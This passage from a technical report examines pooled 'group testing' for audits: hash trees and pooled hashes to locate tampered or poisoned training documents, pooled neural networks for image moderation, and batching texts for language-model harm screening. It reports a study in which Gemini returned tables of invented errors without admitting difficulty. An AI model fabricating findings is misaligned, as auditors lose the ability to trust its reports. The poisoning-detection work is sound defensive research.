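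A hash tree is another option. The auditor hashes the documents, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. To find changes, the auditor starts at the root and follows the branches that no longer match. This is like binary splitting with every possible halving prepared in advance. Checking a single document takes about 20 other hashes from the tree. Only the root needs trusted storage, and it takes 32 bytes, a thousandth of the size of the pooled record.

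But the rest of the tree usually has to sit in ordinary storage, where an attacker who can edit the corpus may be able to edit it too. If the attacker deletes that part of the tree, the root still proves that something changed but cannot show what. A list of document hashes in ordinary storage has the same weakness. The pooled record can locate up to d changes even if the attacker has destroyed everything outside trusted storage.

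Pooled hashes are therefore useful when trusted storage has room for thousands of hashes but not for one per document. Minematsu and Kamiya (2019), in *Symmetric-Key Corruption Detection*, note that storage systems usually keep such records in a small trusted place, such as secure hardware or an isolated server. Saving space matters more for very large corpora. The table gives calculated record sizes for the polynomial construction, using the best k for each. It includes d = 250 because 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

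| Documents | One hash per document | Pooled hashes, d = 10 | Pooled hashes, d = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 MB | 32 kB | 8.1 MB |
| 10 billion | 320 GB | 86 kB | 18 MB |

For a million documents and d = 250, pooling makes the record only four times smaller, which is hardly worth the trouble. For ten billion documents, it shrinks the record from 320 GB to a file small enough to email. Pooling saves no space if d is too large for the corpus. At d = 1,000, Huang and Liu's lower bound is more than a million pools, so an auditor with a million documents might as well store one hash for each.

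Other methods can make the record even smaller. Minematsu and Kamiya use keyed hashes that let the auditor calculate the values for some pools from those for others. In their storage examples, this makes the record about 15 to 70 times smaller than in earlier schemes that locate the same number of changes. De Bonis and Di Crescenzo (2011), in *A Group Testing Approach to Improved Corruption Localizing Hashing*, save space by accepting a list that contains every change but may also include some unaltered data.

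### When more than d documents change

If more than d documents change, all of them stay on the list of suspects, but some unaltered ones may stay too. With the 992-pool design and 20 documents altered at random, elimination would almost certainly still return exactly those 20. With 100 altered at random, about 27% of the unaltered documents would also remain suspects, and with 250, about 99% would. The auditor could then learn little more from the record than that someone has tampered with the corpus, and would have to go back to a complete backup. An attacker could cause this deliberately by changing one character in each of a few hundred documents.

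### Changed does not mean harmful

Hashes can show only whether a document is the same as the approved version. If the corpus already contained 250 poisoned documents at approval, every later check would still match. Hashes also can't distinguish harmless changes from malicious ones. If an engineer converts the line endings in every document, all 992 pools will fail to match. Finding harm that was there from the start requires testing the documents' content, and dilution can weaken such a test.

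## Image moderation with pooled neural networks

Moderators usually check images with a neural network trained to tell acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones. Social media companies run such classifiers on millions of uploads a day, nearly all of them harmless. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade, 2023) cites a prevalence of unacceptable images of 0.03–0.14% for Facebook and 6% for Reddit.

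ResNeXt-101, an image classifier from 2017, needs about 16.5 billion multiply-and-add operations to check a single picture. Engineers usually try to reduce the computation in each run of the network, called a forward pass. *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning* (Liang and Zou, 2020) instead reduced the number of passes by testing several pictures in each one. Ghosh and colleagues followed up three years later and knew of no other published work that combined pooled testing with neural networks. Both studies used ResNeXt-101, so their absolute computation figures are out of date, but the trade-offs they measured apply to any classifier built in layers.

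### Merging images inside the network

A network like ResNeXt-101 passes an image through many layers. The early layers turn the pixels into numerical features that capture things like edges and textures, and the later layers use those features to classify the image. Liang and Zou tried three ways of merging the images in a pool.

The simplest way to pool images is to average their pixels and give the network the blended picture. This adds almost no work per image, but it makes each one fainter. In a pool of four, a gun appears at a quarter of its original contrast, overlaid with three other pictures.

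Liang and Zou also tried merging features. The early layers process each image separately, then the program merges the results and runs the later layers once for the whole pool. The researchers merged after the first 20% of the layers and kept the largest value of each feature instead of the average. A strong signal from one image therefore doesn't shrink as more images join the pool, although a stronger signal from a harmless image can mask it.

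In tree merging, the program merges the images in pairs, runs a few more layers, and repeats both steps on the results until one set of features is left.

None of the three methods adds parameters to the network. Liang and Zou started from the weights of the single-image classifier and trained it further on pools, half of which contained at least one harmful image.

The formula from the start of the report, a + br for the computation needed to test a pool of r images, fits feature merging well. Here b is the computation in the early layers, which run once per image, and a is the computation in the later layers, which run once per pool. If testing one image alone takes 1 unit of computation, Liang and Zou's results imply that b is about 0.22 and a about 0.78. The computation per image is then 0.22 + 0.78/r, which stays above 22% of the computation for separate tests however large the pool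 is. With pixel averaging, b is almost zero and the possible saving is much larger, but only if the network can still recognise a gun in the blended image.

### Searching 48,800 images for firearms

Liang and Zou built a test set of 48,800 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. About 0.1% showed firearms, which stood in for the harmful images. Liang and Zou left out classes such as "holster" and "military uniform", whose pictures might or might not include a gun.

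They combined the merging methods with three testing schemes. The two-round scheme is Dorfman's. The multi-round scheme splits each positive pool into smaller pools before testing images separately. The one-round scheme puts every image into two pools and uses elimination. The table gives their main results, with computation as a share of what testing every image separately needs.

| Scheme | Merging | Pool size | Firearms found | Harmless images flagged | Tests | Computation |
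|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | none | 1 | 100% | 0.18% | 48,800 | 100% |
| Two rounds | pixels | 2 | 92% | 0.08% | 27,394 | 56.14% |
| Two rounds | pixels | 4 | 64% | 0.07% | 18,864 | 38.66% |
| Two rounds | features | 8 | 100% | 0.04% | 8,356 | 36.49% |
| Two rounds | features | 16 | 100% | 0.07% | 9,338 | 39.88% |
| Two rounds | tree | 8 | 100% | 0.05% | 9,308 | 31.76% |
| Two rounds | tree | 16 | 100% | 0.08% | 15,626 | 46.09% |
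| Multi-round | features | 16 | 100% | 0.02% | 5,130 | 30.55% |
| Multi-round | tree | 16 | 100% | 0.02% | 6,726 | 26.43% |
| One round | tree | 4 | 100% | 0.11% | 24,400 | 61.08% |

Averaging pixels missed 8% of the firearms in pools of two and 36% in pools of four. Merging features or using a tree missed none, even in pools of 16.

Dilution still caused errors with feature merging, but they were false alarms rather than missed firearms. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the test set had only 50 distinct firearm images, so at most 50 pools could correctly test positive. The number of retests shows how many pools tested positive, and any beyond 50 were false alarms. With feature merging, at least 0.3% of the harmless pools of two tested positive, rising to about 1% for pools of four, 4% for pools of eight and 11% for pools of 16. With tree merging and pools of 16, the figure was about 25%.

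These false alarms explain why larger pools did not always save work. In the two-round scheme with tree merging and pools of 16, the second round retested 12,576 images, of which at most 800 came from pools that contained a firearm. Liang and Zou attribute the extra computation to the number of images in each positive pool, but most of those pools contained no firearm. Their multi-round scheme addresses the false alarms by retesting in smaller pools, which the network classifies more accurately. It can also reuse early features from previous rounds. The best setting needed 26.43% of the computation of testing each image separately. In the same scheme, feature merging needed fewer tests than tree merging but more computation, because each test takes less computation with tree merging.

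Pooling also reduced the share of harmless images that the system flagged, from 0.18% with separate tests to as little as 0.01% with multi-round testing in pools of eight. With pooling, an image had to test positive at least twice before the system flagged it. A moderator could probably get a similar benefit without pooling by checking flagged images again, which would add little work because so few images are flagged.

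The perfect detection rates are somewhat uncertain because they come from only 50 firearm images, each run through each scheme once. A method that misses 5.8% of firearms would still find all 50 about one time in 20. The poor results for pixel averaging are clearer, since it found 46 of the 50 in pools of two and 32 in pools of four.

The one-round scheme is the closest to a cover-free design, but with two pools per image, it is guaranteed to clear every harmless image only if there is at most one harmful image. It worked with 50 harmful images because they were so rare. If every test had been correct, the scheme would have flagged a harmless image only when both of its pools contained a firearm, which would happen to fewer than one harmless image on average. It flagged about 54, so nearly all of them came from the network's mistakes and not from using only two pools per image.

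### Sharing the early layers between pools

A guarantee that covers more harmful images requires more pools per image, which normally means more work per image. With a = 0.78 and b = 0.22, the fixed work is about 3.5 times the work of adding an image. A design that repeats the early layers for every pool therefore cannot save work if d is more than three, because it would fail the condition a > db from the section on cover-free designs.

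Ghosh and colleagues' network runs the early layers once for each image and reuses the stored features in every pool that contains the image. Let b be the computation for the early layers on one image, and a the computation for the remaining layers on one pool or one separately tested image. With n images in t pools and each image in w pools, reusing the features reduces the total from ta + wnb to ta + nb. Testing every image separately takes na + nb, so pooling takes less computation whenever there are fewer pools than images, apart from the small amount needed to merge the features.

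Each batch of 100 images is tested in 50 pools of eight. Each image goes into four pools, and no two images share more than one pool, so the design is 3-cover-free.

For each batch, the early layers run 100 times and the later layers 50 times. The calculated computation per image is therefore 0.22 + 0.78/2 = 0.61 of that for a separate test, which agrees with the measured figure. Ghosh (2024) reports 10.1 billion operations per image with pooling and 16.5 billion without in *Compressed Sensing*, a doctoral thesis that gives a later account of the work. If the early layers had run again for every pool, pooling would have taken about 1.3 times as much computation as separate tests.

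Ghosh and colleagues write that Liang and Zou's one-round scheme recomputed the early features for every pool. That seems inconsistent with the scheme's reported relative computation of 61.08%, because running two full sets of tree-merged pools of four would have required about 70%. The reported figure would be expected if the early layers ran once per image and the later layers half as often, as in Ghosh and colleagues' own design.

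Sharing the early layers doesn't remove the limit on pool size. A design that puts each of n images into w pools, with r images per pool, needs wn/r pools. With four pools per image and eight images per pool, it needs half as many tests as there are images, whatever the size of the collection. The running example needs only 992 pools because each pool holds up to 32,768 items. If a network can handle only 16 images at once, putting each of a million images into 31 pools requires more than 1.9 million tests. Even with 11 pools per image, the minimum for d = 10 when every image shares its pools, the design would require 687,500 tests.

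Small batches partly avoid this problem because each one needs a guarantee for only a few harmful images. They also reduce storage. The features of one image fill 512 grids of 28 by 28 numbers, or about 1.6 MB at four bytes per number, so a batch of 100 takes 160 MB, while a million images would take 1.6 TB. But the guarantee depends on how the harmful images are spread across batches. If someone uploads ten of them together and they land in the same batch, that batch exceeds its limit of three, even if the rest of the collection is clean. Shuffling the images first makes this unlikely at low prevalence. About 1.8% of shuffled batches would have more than three harmful images at 1% prevalence, but about 74% would at 5%.

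### Counting harmful images

Ghosh and colleagues also changed the network's output so that the pooled test counts harmful images. For a pool of eight, the network has nine outputs, one for each possible count from zero to eight.

In the six-pool example from the start of the report, counts would identify both harmful samples exactly, using the same pools. Samples 3 and 7 were harmful, and elimination could not clear sample 8. With counts, pools A, D, E and F would each have a count of one harmful sample. The negative pools leave only samples 3, 7 and 8 as suspects. Sample 7 is the only suspect in pool D, so it must be harmful. Pool E contains both 7 and 8 but has a count of one, so 8 is harmless. Pool A contains 3 and 8, so 3 must be its harmful sample.

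Counts also lower the minimum number of tests, because each result can distinguish more cases. If exactly ten of a million items are harmful, the minimum falls from 178 yes-or-no tests to 52 tests that each report a number from zero to ten.

A neural network sometimes miscounts, so the decoder cannot treat every count as exact. Ghosh and colleagues borrow a method from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries when most of the entries are zero. The decoder gives each image i a score xᵢ between 0 and 1. If y_q is the reported count for pool q, it chooses the scores that minimise

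Σ_q (y_q − sum of the scores in pool q)² + λ Σᵢ xᵢ.

The first part penalises scores that disagree with the counts. The second part penalises high scores, which favours explanations with few harmful images, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The decoder then flags every image whose score is above a threshold. Ghosh and colleagues call this method constrained LASSO. They also tested a version that allows only scores of 0 or 1, which they solved with integer programming.

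Decoding adds little to the processing time. In Ghosh's measurements, the network takes about 3 milliseconds per image. At 10%, the tested prevalence with the slowest decoding, constrained LASSO took about 0.01 milliseconds per image and integer programming about 0.16, both running on 12 processes.

The counts were usually within one of the true number, and only about 2% of harmless pools tested positive. Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the network was counting guns instead of images. They made 100 pools that each had a single gun picture, which showed two guns, and the network counted one harmful image in 97 of them.

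### Missed pools and rising prevalence

Elimination is especially vulnerable to missed detections. Suppose the network misses 5% of the pools that contain a harmful image, and the misses are independent. In a design with four pools per image, elimination keeps a harmful image only if all four pools test positive, which has a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. In Dorfman's scheme, the image is in only one pool in the first round, so it survives that round 95% of the time. Putting each image in more pools to help clear harmless images therefore makes elimination more likely to discard harmful ones.

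One remedy is to flag any image with at least three positive pools out of four. With the same error rate, this flags about 98.6% of the harmful images. It also flags more harmless images, because they have three positive pools more often than four, especially when many images are harmful. Constrained LASSO and integer programming can also correct a wrong result, because they fit a solution to all 50 counts together.

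Ghosh and colleagues compared these methods at nine prevalences from 0.1% to 10%. For each prevalence, they mixed firearm images from the Internet Movie Firearms Database with harmless ImageNet images to make a set of a million. They made similar sets of 100,000 from security-camera images with and without knives. They measured sensitivity, the share of harmful images that a method flags, and specificity, the share of harmless images that it clears.

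Constrained LASSO and integer programming had much higher sensitivity than elimination or Dorfman's scheme with pools of eight. The network missed positive pools more often at low prevalence, where most of them contain a single harmful image that it can overlook. The three-out-of-four rule also improved sensitivity but lowered specificity.

At high prevalence, the methods differed mainly in specificity. Elimination's specificity fell sharply because it flagged the many harmless images that appeared only in pools with harmful ones. The three-out-of-four rule did so badly that Ghosh and colleagues judged it unviable. Counts help because, when the network finds two harmful images in a pool of eight, the decoder can usually flag only two, while elimination might flag all eight. Of the two decoders that use counts, constrained LASSO had better sensitivity and integer programming had better specificity.

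The table shows how much of the problem with elimination comes from the design itself. The two middle columns are calculated for the 50-pool design with perfect tests. The last two give the measured time to process a million images from the firearms sets on one graphics processor. Testing each image separately took 5,899 seconds.

| Prevalence | Harmless images flagged by elimination | Harmless images flagged by three-out-of-four rule | Dorfman's scheme, seconds | Counting with integer programming, seconds |
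|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 2,081 | 3,004 |
| 1% | 0.002% | 0.12% | 2,353 | 2,992 |
| 2% | 0.03% | 0.8% | 2,669 | 3,008 |
| 4% | 0.4% | 5% | 3,152 | 2,988 |
| 5% | 0.8% | 8.5% | 3,404 | 2,983 |
| 10% | 7.4% | 35% | 4,315 | 2,984 |

The counting method takes about the same time at every prevalence because it always runs the same 50 pools per batch. Dorfman's scheme slows down as more pools test positive and need a second round. Dorfman's scheme was faster up to a prevalence of 3%, and the counting method was faster from 4%. Dorfman's scheme is therefore faster at the prevalence Ghosh and colleagues cite for Facebook, where the reason to use the counting method would be that it misses fewer harmful images. At Reddit's 6%, the counting method is also faster.

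These experiments are a stronger test than Liang and Zou's study, which included 50 firearms. However, the million-image sets are drawn from only 931 distinct firearm images and 48,800 harmless ones. At a prevalence of 10%, each firearm image appears about 107 times, pooled with different images each time. The experiments therefore test how well the network handles different pools, but provide less evidence of how it would handle new kinds of firearm pictures.

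Two other choices by Ghosh and colleagues probably made the task easier. They removed test images in which the firearm was not the main subject, and a small gun in the background seems more likely to disappear when features merge. They also tuned the counting decoders separately for each prevalence, using validation images mixed in the same proportion. A moderator would have to estimate the prevalence first and might get it wrong.

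Tree merging required the least computation in Liang and Zou's experiments. Ghosh and colleagues tried it in early experiments on the movie firearms images but found its accuracy poor, so they used feature merging throughout.

Shrinking the images is another way to reduce computation. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, which should cut the computation for this type of network to about a quarter, well below the 61% that the pooled design needs. In the firearms test, checking shrunken images individually gave lower specificity than using the counting methods on full-sized ones. When Ghosh and colleagues combined shrinking with pooling, sensitivity fell for every method, though they thought the loss might be acceptable for some uses.

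### Images that fit no known category

A classifier trained to detect guns cannot be expected to find other kinds of unwanted images. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested pooling on a forum where every picture should show the same subject, such as cars, and anything else is off-topic. The off-topic pictures in the test came from categories the network had not seen in training.

They first recorded what the network's features look like for pools with only on-topic pictures. They then scored how unusual each new pool's features were, and estimated its number of off-topic pictures by comparing that score with the scores of pools whose contents they knew.

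Finding off-topic pictures was harder than finding firearms. About 11% of fully on-topic pools tested positive, compared with 2% in the firearms task, and the method often miscounted the off-topic pictures in pools that had two or more. Constrained LASSO found more of the off-topic pictures than Dorfman's scheme at prevalences up to 1%, but Dorfman's scheme did better at higher prevalences. On 100,000 pictures from the car test, checking each picture separately took about 437 seconds and constrained LASSO took about 303. Dorfman's scheme took 254 seconds at a prevalence of 0.1% and 466 at 10%.

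### Later work

Some later research improves the decoding step. In *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing*, Grampurohit, Mulleti and Rajwade (2025) train a neural network to identify harmful items from noisy counts. They can also recover which items were in which pools by measuring how the network's outputs respond to small changes in the counts. This is some evidence that the network has learned the structure of the design rather than just memorised its training examples.

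Other researchers process several inputs together but get a separate answer for each one. *CollagePrompt* (2024) arranges pictures in a grid, for example three by three, and prompts the vision-language model GPT-4V to label each one. The pictures don't overlap, but if a three-by-three grid is no larger than a single picture, each image keeps only a ninth of its pixels. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) merges the inputs of several tasks, such as object detection and text analysis, runs them through a shared network and then separates the results.

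Liang and Zou suggested text as a direction for future work. *RevMUX* (2024) applies similar merging to language models, including BERT, T5 and LLaMA. It runs the early layers on each text separately, combines the results into one representation for the later layers, then separates the answers. It is meant to speed up ordinary language-model tasks, not to search for rare harmful texts. It also requires access to the model's internal layers, which an auditor using a commercial model through its public interface doesn't have. That auditor can still pool texts by putting several into one prompt.

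## Text and log entries read in batches by a language model

A language model can check a text for harm given only the text and written instructions. An auditor who puts many documents or log entries into one prompt pays for the instructions once instead of once per item. Companies usually charge for access to these models by the token (a word or piece of a word), so the auditor can calculate the cost of any pooling plan before running it.

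### The cost in tokens

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each of the million entries in the running example takes 500. The fixed number of tokens per test, a, is then four times the number each entry adds, b. A cover-free design for ten harmful items can use fewer tokens than testing each entry separately only if a is more than ten times b, so every such design uses more tokens here.

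The table compares calculated figures for five plans. The last column assumes that repeated instructions cost a tenth of the normal price, for reasons explained below.

| Plan | Times each entry is read | Longest prompt, tokens | Total tokens, billions | Total with cheap instructions, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 1 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| Separate batches of 20 | 1 | 12,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
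| Dorfman's two rounds, pools of 316 | 1, plus retests | 160,000 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Cover-free design, 11,099 pools | 11 | 507,000 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Cover-free design, 992 pools | 31 | 16 million | 15.5 | 15.5 |

The 992-pool design uses over six times as many tokens as separate prompts because the model reads every entry 31 times. Its pools are also far too long for most current Claude models, which have a context window (the longest text a model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The pools in the 11,099-pool design would fit, but that design uses more than twice as many tokens as separate prompts.

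Batches that don't overlap take much less compute, and they are enough because a language model can give more than one result per pool. For example, a model that reads 20 numbered entries can list the numbers of the harmful ones.

Batching saves only the cost of the repeated instructions, which is at most 80% of the total here. Prompt caching saves most of that cost without batching. The provider stores the processed instructions and charges less each time a prompt reuses them. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on most models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, its most expensive current model. If the instructions are already cached, batching can save at most 29% of the cost of separate prompts at the one-tenth rate and 9% at the one-fortieth rate.

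Batching saves more when the entries are short. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers, estimates that checking a billion posts a month, each 100 characters or about 29 tokens long, would cost $3,610 with the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. The estimate includes the posts and the answers but not the instructions. By our calculation, 2,000 tokens of cached instructions for every post would add $20,000, or $1,000 if the posts were sent in batches of 20. The guide recommends putting several messages in each prompt when moderation doesn't have to be immediate, but warns that larger batches may slightly reduce quality.

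With posts this short and no caching, a is 70 times b, and even the 992-pool design uses fewer tokens than separate prompts. For a million posts, it would use about 890 tokens per post instead of about 2,030, and each pool would barely fit in a 1-million-token window. But separate batches of 20 posts would use only about 130 tokens per post.

Each call's fixed overhead is also larger if the auditor counts time instead of money. Qu, Madden and Li (2026), in *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, timed five commercial models on five tasks. Each call had a fixed delay of 0.39 to 1.67 seconds, while an extra input token added at most 0.0003 seconds and often almost nothing. On three of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash took over 100 seconds to process 100 documents in separate calls, but around 10 seconds in one call. Saving time is therefore a good reason to use batches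 if the provider limits how many calls can run at once, but an auditor who can run thousands of calls in parallel has less to gain.

### Reading everything with a cheap model

Using a cheaper model for the first reading saves far more than pooling does. In November 2026, Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and Fable 5.2 cost $8. With cached instructions, checking the million entries separately would cost about $70 with Haiku and $4,400 with Fable. Answers of ten tokens each would add $5 with Haiku. Batching could not reduce the Fable cost below $4,000, the price of reading each entry once.

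Suppose Haiku reads everything and Fable rereads only the entries that Haiku flags. If Haiku flags 1%, the second reading costs about $44 and the whole audit about $120. Even if Haiku flags 10%, the total is about $515. These figures use standard prices, which Anthropic halves for work that can wait.

Like Dorfman's plan, this one uses a cheap first round to decide what needs a closer look. Here the first round tests entries individually, so there is no dilution, but anything the cheap model misses never reaches the better one. The auditor can reduce that risk by telling the cheap model to flag every doubtful case, which is affordable if flagging ten times as many entries adds only $400 to the cost.

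Haiku would lose much of its price advantage on long pools. Its price rises fivefold, to $0.50 per million tokens, for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Reading Dorfman's pools of 316 entries, at 160,000 tokens each, would therefore cost about $250 in total, more than three times as much as reading the entries in separate prompts with cached instructions.

### How often models miss harm in long prompts

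A batch saves money only if the model still detects a harmful entry among the harmless ones. Results from four relevant studies range from almost no loss in performance to near-total failure.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested LLaMA-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They drew sentences at random from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, numbered them, and asked each model to list the harmful ones. The prompts were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and each setting had 128 random trials.

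The dilution test kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. All three models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the prompt grew. Across prompt lengths, LLaMA-3 also found fewer harmful sentences when it read them together in one prompt than when it read them one at a time. Harmful sentences near the start were generally easiest to find and those near the end hardest. Qwen2.5 and Mistral showed the same patterns at up to 30,000 tokens.

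The models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly accurately even when they picked the wrong ones. This accuracy may not carry over to pooled tests, even though those tests don't need to identify the harmful entry. At least 5% of the sentences in the prevalence tests were harmful, compared with one entry in 100,000 in the running example. When a pool contains at most one harmful entry, counting harmful entries is nearly the same task as finding them.

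Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, found much less dilution. They studied software agents that keep written notes about a map, such as a note that a certain square is safe. After part of the map changed, GPT-4o compared 64 notes with the new map and judged whether each was out of date. The table shows the results by number of notes per prompt, averaged over 50 maps.

| Notes per prompt | Prompts needed | Outdated notes found | Share of flags that were correct | Tokens |
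|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 99.5% | 89.2% | 18,700 |
| 5 | 13 | 99.0% | 87.1% | 5,200 |
| 10 | 7 | 98.4% | 85.6% | 3,100 |
| 20 | 4 | 95.5% | 81.2% | 2,200 |

With 20 notes per prompt, GPT-4o used less than an eighth of the tokens, but the share of outdated notes it missed rose from 0.5% to 4.5%. Most of that rise came between 10 and 20 notes per prompt, so the share missed may not stay small in larger batches.

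The task was easier than most audits because each note was a single line and the model had to compare it with a map in the same prompt. Sun and Zhang also required a verdict and a short reason for every note. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked the model only to list the harmful sentences by number and to output nothing if unsure, which makes it easier to skip a sentence. An auditor can require a verdict on every entry at modest cost. If each verdict takes 17 tokens, about as many as in Qu and colleagues' shorter tasks, and output costs five times as much as input, the verdicts add 17% to the cost of reading 500-token entries.

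Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report the worst result in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. It found 3 of 6 errors when it read papers one at a time and 18 of 30 (60%) in two small batches, but only 4 of 144 (2.8%) in what they call the large-batch test.

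With the large batches, Gemini returned neat tables of errors that appeared in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". It did not report any difficulty.

Batch size probably doesn't explain the collapse. The large-batch test used six batches of eight papers, but Gemini found 15 of the 21 errors in one of the small batches, which had seven papers. A single extra paper is unlikely to make such a difference. Parekh and colleagues gave the model web addresses instead of the papers' text, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the cause was an overloaded prompt or failed downloads. If Gemini never received most of the papers, it would have had to invent its findings. Each test also ran only once.

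Whatever the cause, the invented findings show that an auditor should check a model's report before accepting it. Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the source text for every error the model reports. In a pooled audit, this means asking the model to quote the harmful passage instead of just answering yes or no. A program can then reject invented quotations and trace genuine ones to the right entry using very little computation, but it can't recover anything the model missed.

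Qu and colleagues tested the newest models of the four studies: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They put up to 100 short texts in a prompt and asked, for example, whether each film review was positive or each tweet ironic. Accuracy was the same at every batch size. It also stayed steady when the models extracted details from up to ten legal contracts of about 9,800 tokens each, although that task differs from looking for harm.

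One of Qu and colleagues' tasks was closer to an audit, because the models had to find the only relevant abstract among 100 scientific ones. On this task, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied with batch size. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, since a single mistake changes the score a lot when only one abstract is relevant. They may be right, but having only one relevant abstract also makes the task a poor measure of how often the models miss a rare item. The steady accuracy on reviews and tweets provides little evidence about this either, because those sets contained many positive examples.

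Together, the studies suggest that dilution was serious in small models from 2024 and much milder in later commercial ones, at least in batches of short entries. All four used models older than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 generations, so current models may do better still. None measured how often a model correctly answers yes or no for a whole pool with one harmful entry among thousands.

An auditor can measure dilution directly by planting known harmful entries in ordinary batches. If the model finds all 300 planted entries, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of entries like them. This bound doesn't apply to kinds of harmful entries the auditor didn't think to plant.

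### Hwang's formula for dilution

Statisticians have modelled dilution since long before language models existed. Hwang (1976), in *Group Testing with a Dilution Effect*, worked out the best pool size for Dorfman's scheme when large pools can wrongly test negative and each mistake has a cost. Nambiar, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-quantitative group testing for efficient and accurate qPCR screening of pathogens*, give his formula for the chance that a pool of r items tests positive if it contains at least one harmful item. Writing p for the prevalence and δ for the strength of dilution, the chance is

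p / (1 − (1 − p)^(r^δ)).

If δ is 0, the formula gives 1 and there is no dilution. If δ is 1, pooling is useless. The denominator is then the probability that a pool contains anything harmful, so a pool of any size tests positive with probability p, the same as a single item.

When harmful items are rare, the formula is close to 1/r^δ. With weak dilution, such as δ = 0.1, the test would detect a harmful item 74% of the time in a pool of 20, 56% in a pool of 316, and 35% in a pool of 31,250, the average size in the 992-pool design.

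The formula fits some laboratory data fairly well. *Statistical modeling and evaluation of the impact of multiplicity classification thresholds* cites a coronavirus study in which pooled tests detected 93%, 91% and 81% of infections in pools of 5, 10 and 50. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 92%, 89% and 82%. Nambiar and colleagues, however, found that the formula matched real measurements poorly. It also doesn't fit Sun and Zhang's results. In the formula, each doubling of pool size reduces detection by the same proportion, but GPT-4o's detection rate fell more between 10 and 20 notes than between 1 and 10. Results from small batches therefore don't reliably predict detection in a pool of thousands.

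Other models differ in how they treat pools with several harmful items. *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime* (2021) contrasts two. In the first, each harmful item independently has some chance of going unnoticed, so a pool with two is less likely to test negative than a pool with one. In the second, every pool that contains harmful items has the same chance of testing negative, however many it contains. *Bayesian group testing regression with a shape-free dilution curve* (2026) lets detection depend on the share of the pool that is harmful, and estimates that relationship from data. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results fit this last model best, since language models missed more when the harmless text grew and the number of harmful sentences stayed the same.

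### Why overlapping pools make misses worse

As with the pooled images, elimination is more likely to discard a harmful entry when the entry is in more pools. The designs for a million entries put each entry in many more pools, so elimination discards far more of the harmful ones.

Suppose each pool that contains a harmful entry has a 5% chance of testing negative, independently of the others. In the 992-pool design, all 31 pools containing a given harmful entry test positive with probability 0.95³¹, or about 20%, so elimination would keep about two of every ten harmful entries. With 11 pools per entry, it would keep about 57%.

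The result is slightly better if the 5% applies to each harmful entry instead of each pool, because an entry missed in one pool can still survive if another harmful entry turns that pool positive. With ten harmful entries scattered at random in the 992-pool design, the survival rate rises from about 20% to about 30%.

Elimination over 31 pools keeps 95% of harmful entries only if the miss rate per pool is below about 0.17%. GPT-4o missed 0.5% of outdated notes even when it read them one at a time.

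Misses also undermine the check on d from the section on cover-free designs. A short list of suspects no longer proves that few entries are harmful, because elimination may have cleared most of the harmful ones.

### Designs that tolerate errors

The remedy is to require more than one negative result before clearing an entry. Ngo and Rudra show how to do this without leaving harmless entries on the list. If up to e tests may be false negatives, the auditor clears an entry only after at least e + 1 of its pools test negative. To clear every harmless entry, the design must guarantee that, for any d other entries, at least e + 1 of the entry's pools contain none of them. An ordinary cover-free design guarantees only one such pool. If up to e₀ tests may also be false positives, the design must guarantee e₀ more.

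The polynomial construction can provide these extra pools. Each one takes one more evaluation point than the d(k − 1) + 1 of the ordinary design, so the number of points, and of pools per entry, has to be

m = d(k − 1) + e + 1.

For the running example with k = 4 and e = 5, m is 10 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 36. The field needs at least 36 elements, and the smallest such field has 37. The design has 37 × 36 = 1,332 pools, about a third more than before.

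A harmful entry now stays on the list as long as no more than five of its 36 pools miss it. If each pool misses 5% of the time, the average number of misses is 1.8, and the chance of five or fewer is about 99%. Ngo and Rudra's guarantee covers only five errors in the whole set of tests, and the pools of ten harmful entries would usually produce more than that. But extra misses can't leave a harmless entry on the list, and a harmful entry is lost only if more than five of its own pools miss it.

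The table shows the calculated share of harmful entries that remain suspects after the pooled tests, again with independent misses.

| Misses per pool | One pool (Dorfman's first round) | 11 pools, no tolerance | 31 pools, no tolerance | 36 pools, five misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 57% | 20% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 31% | 4% | 85% |

*Multi-Level Group Testing with Application to One-Shot Pooled COVID-19 Tests* (2020) uses the same kind of rule for diluted samples, keeping a patient as a possible case if enough of the patient's pools are positive. The three-out-of-four rule for images in the previous section is another example.

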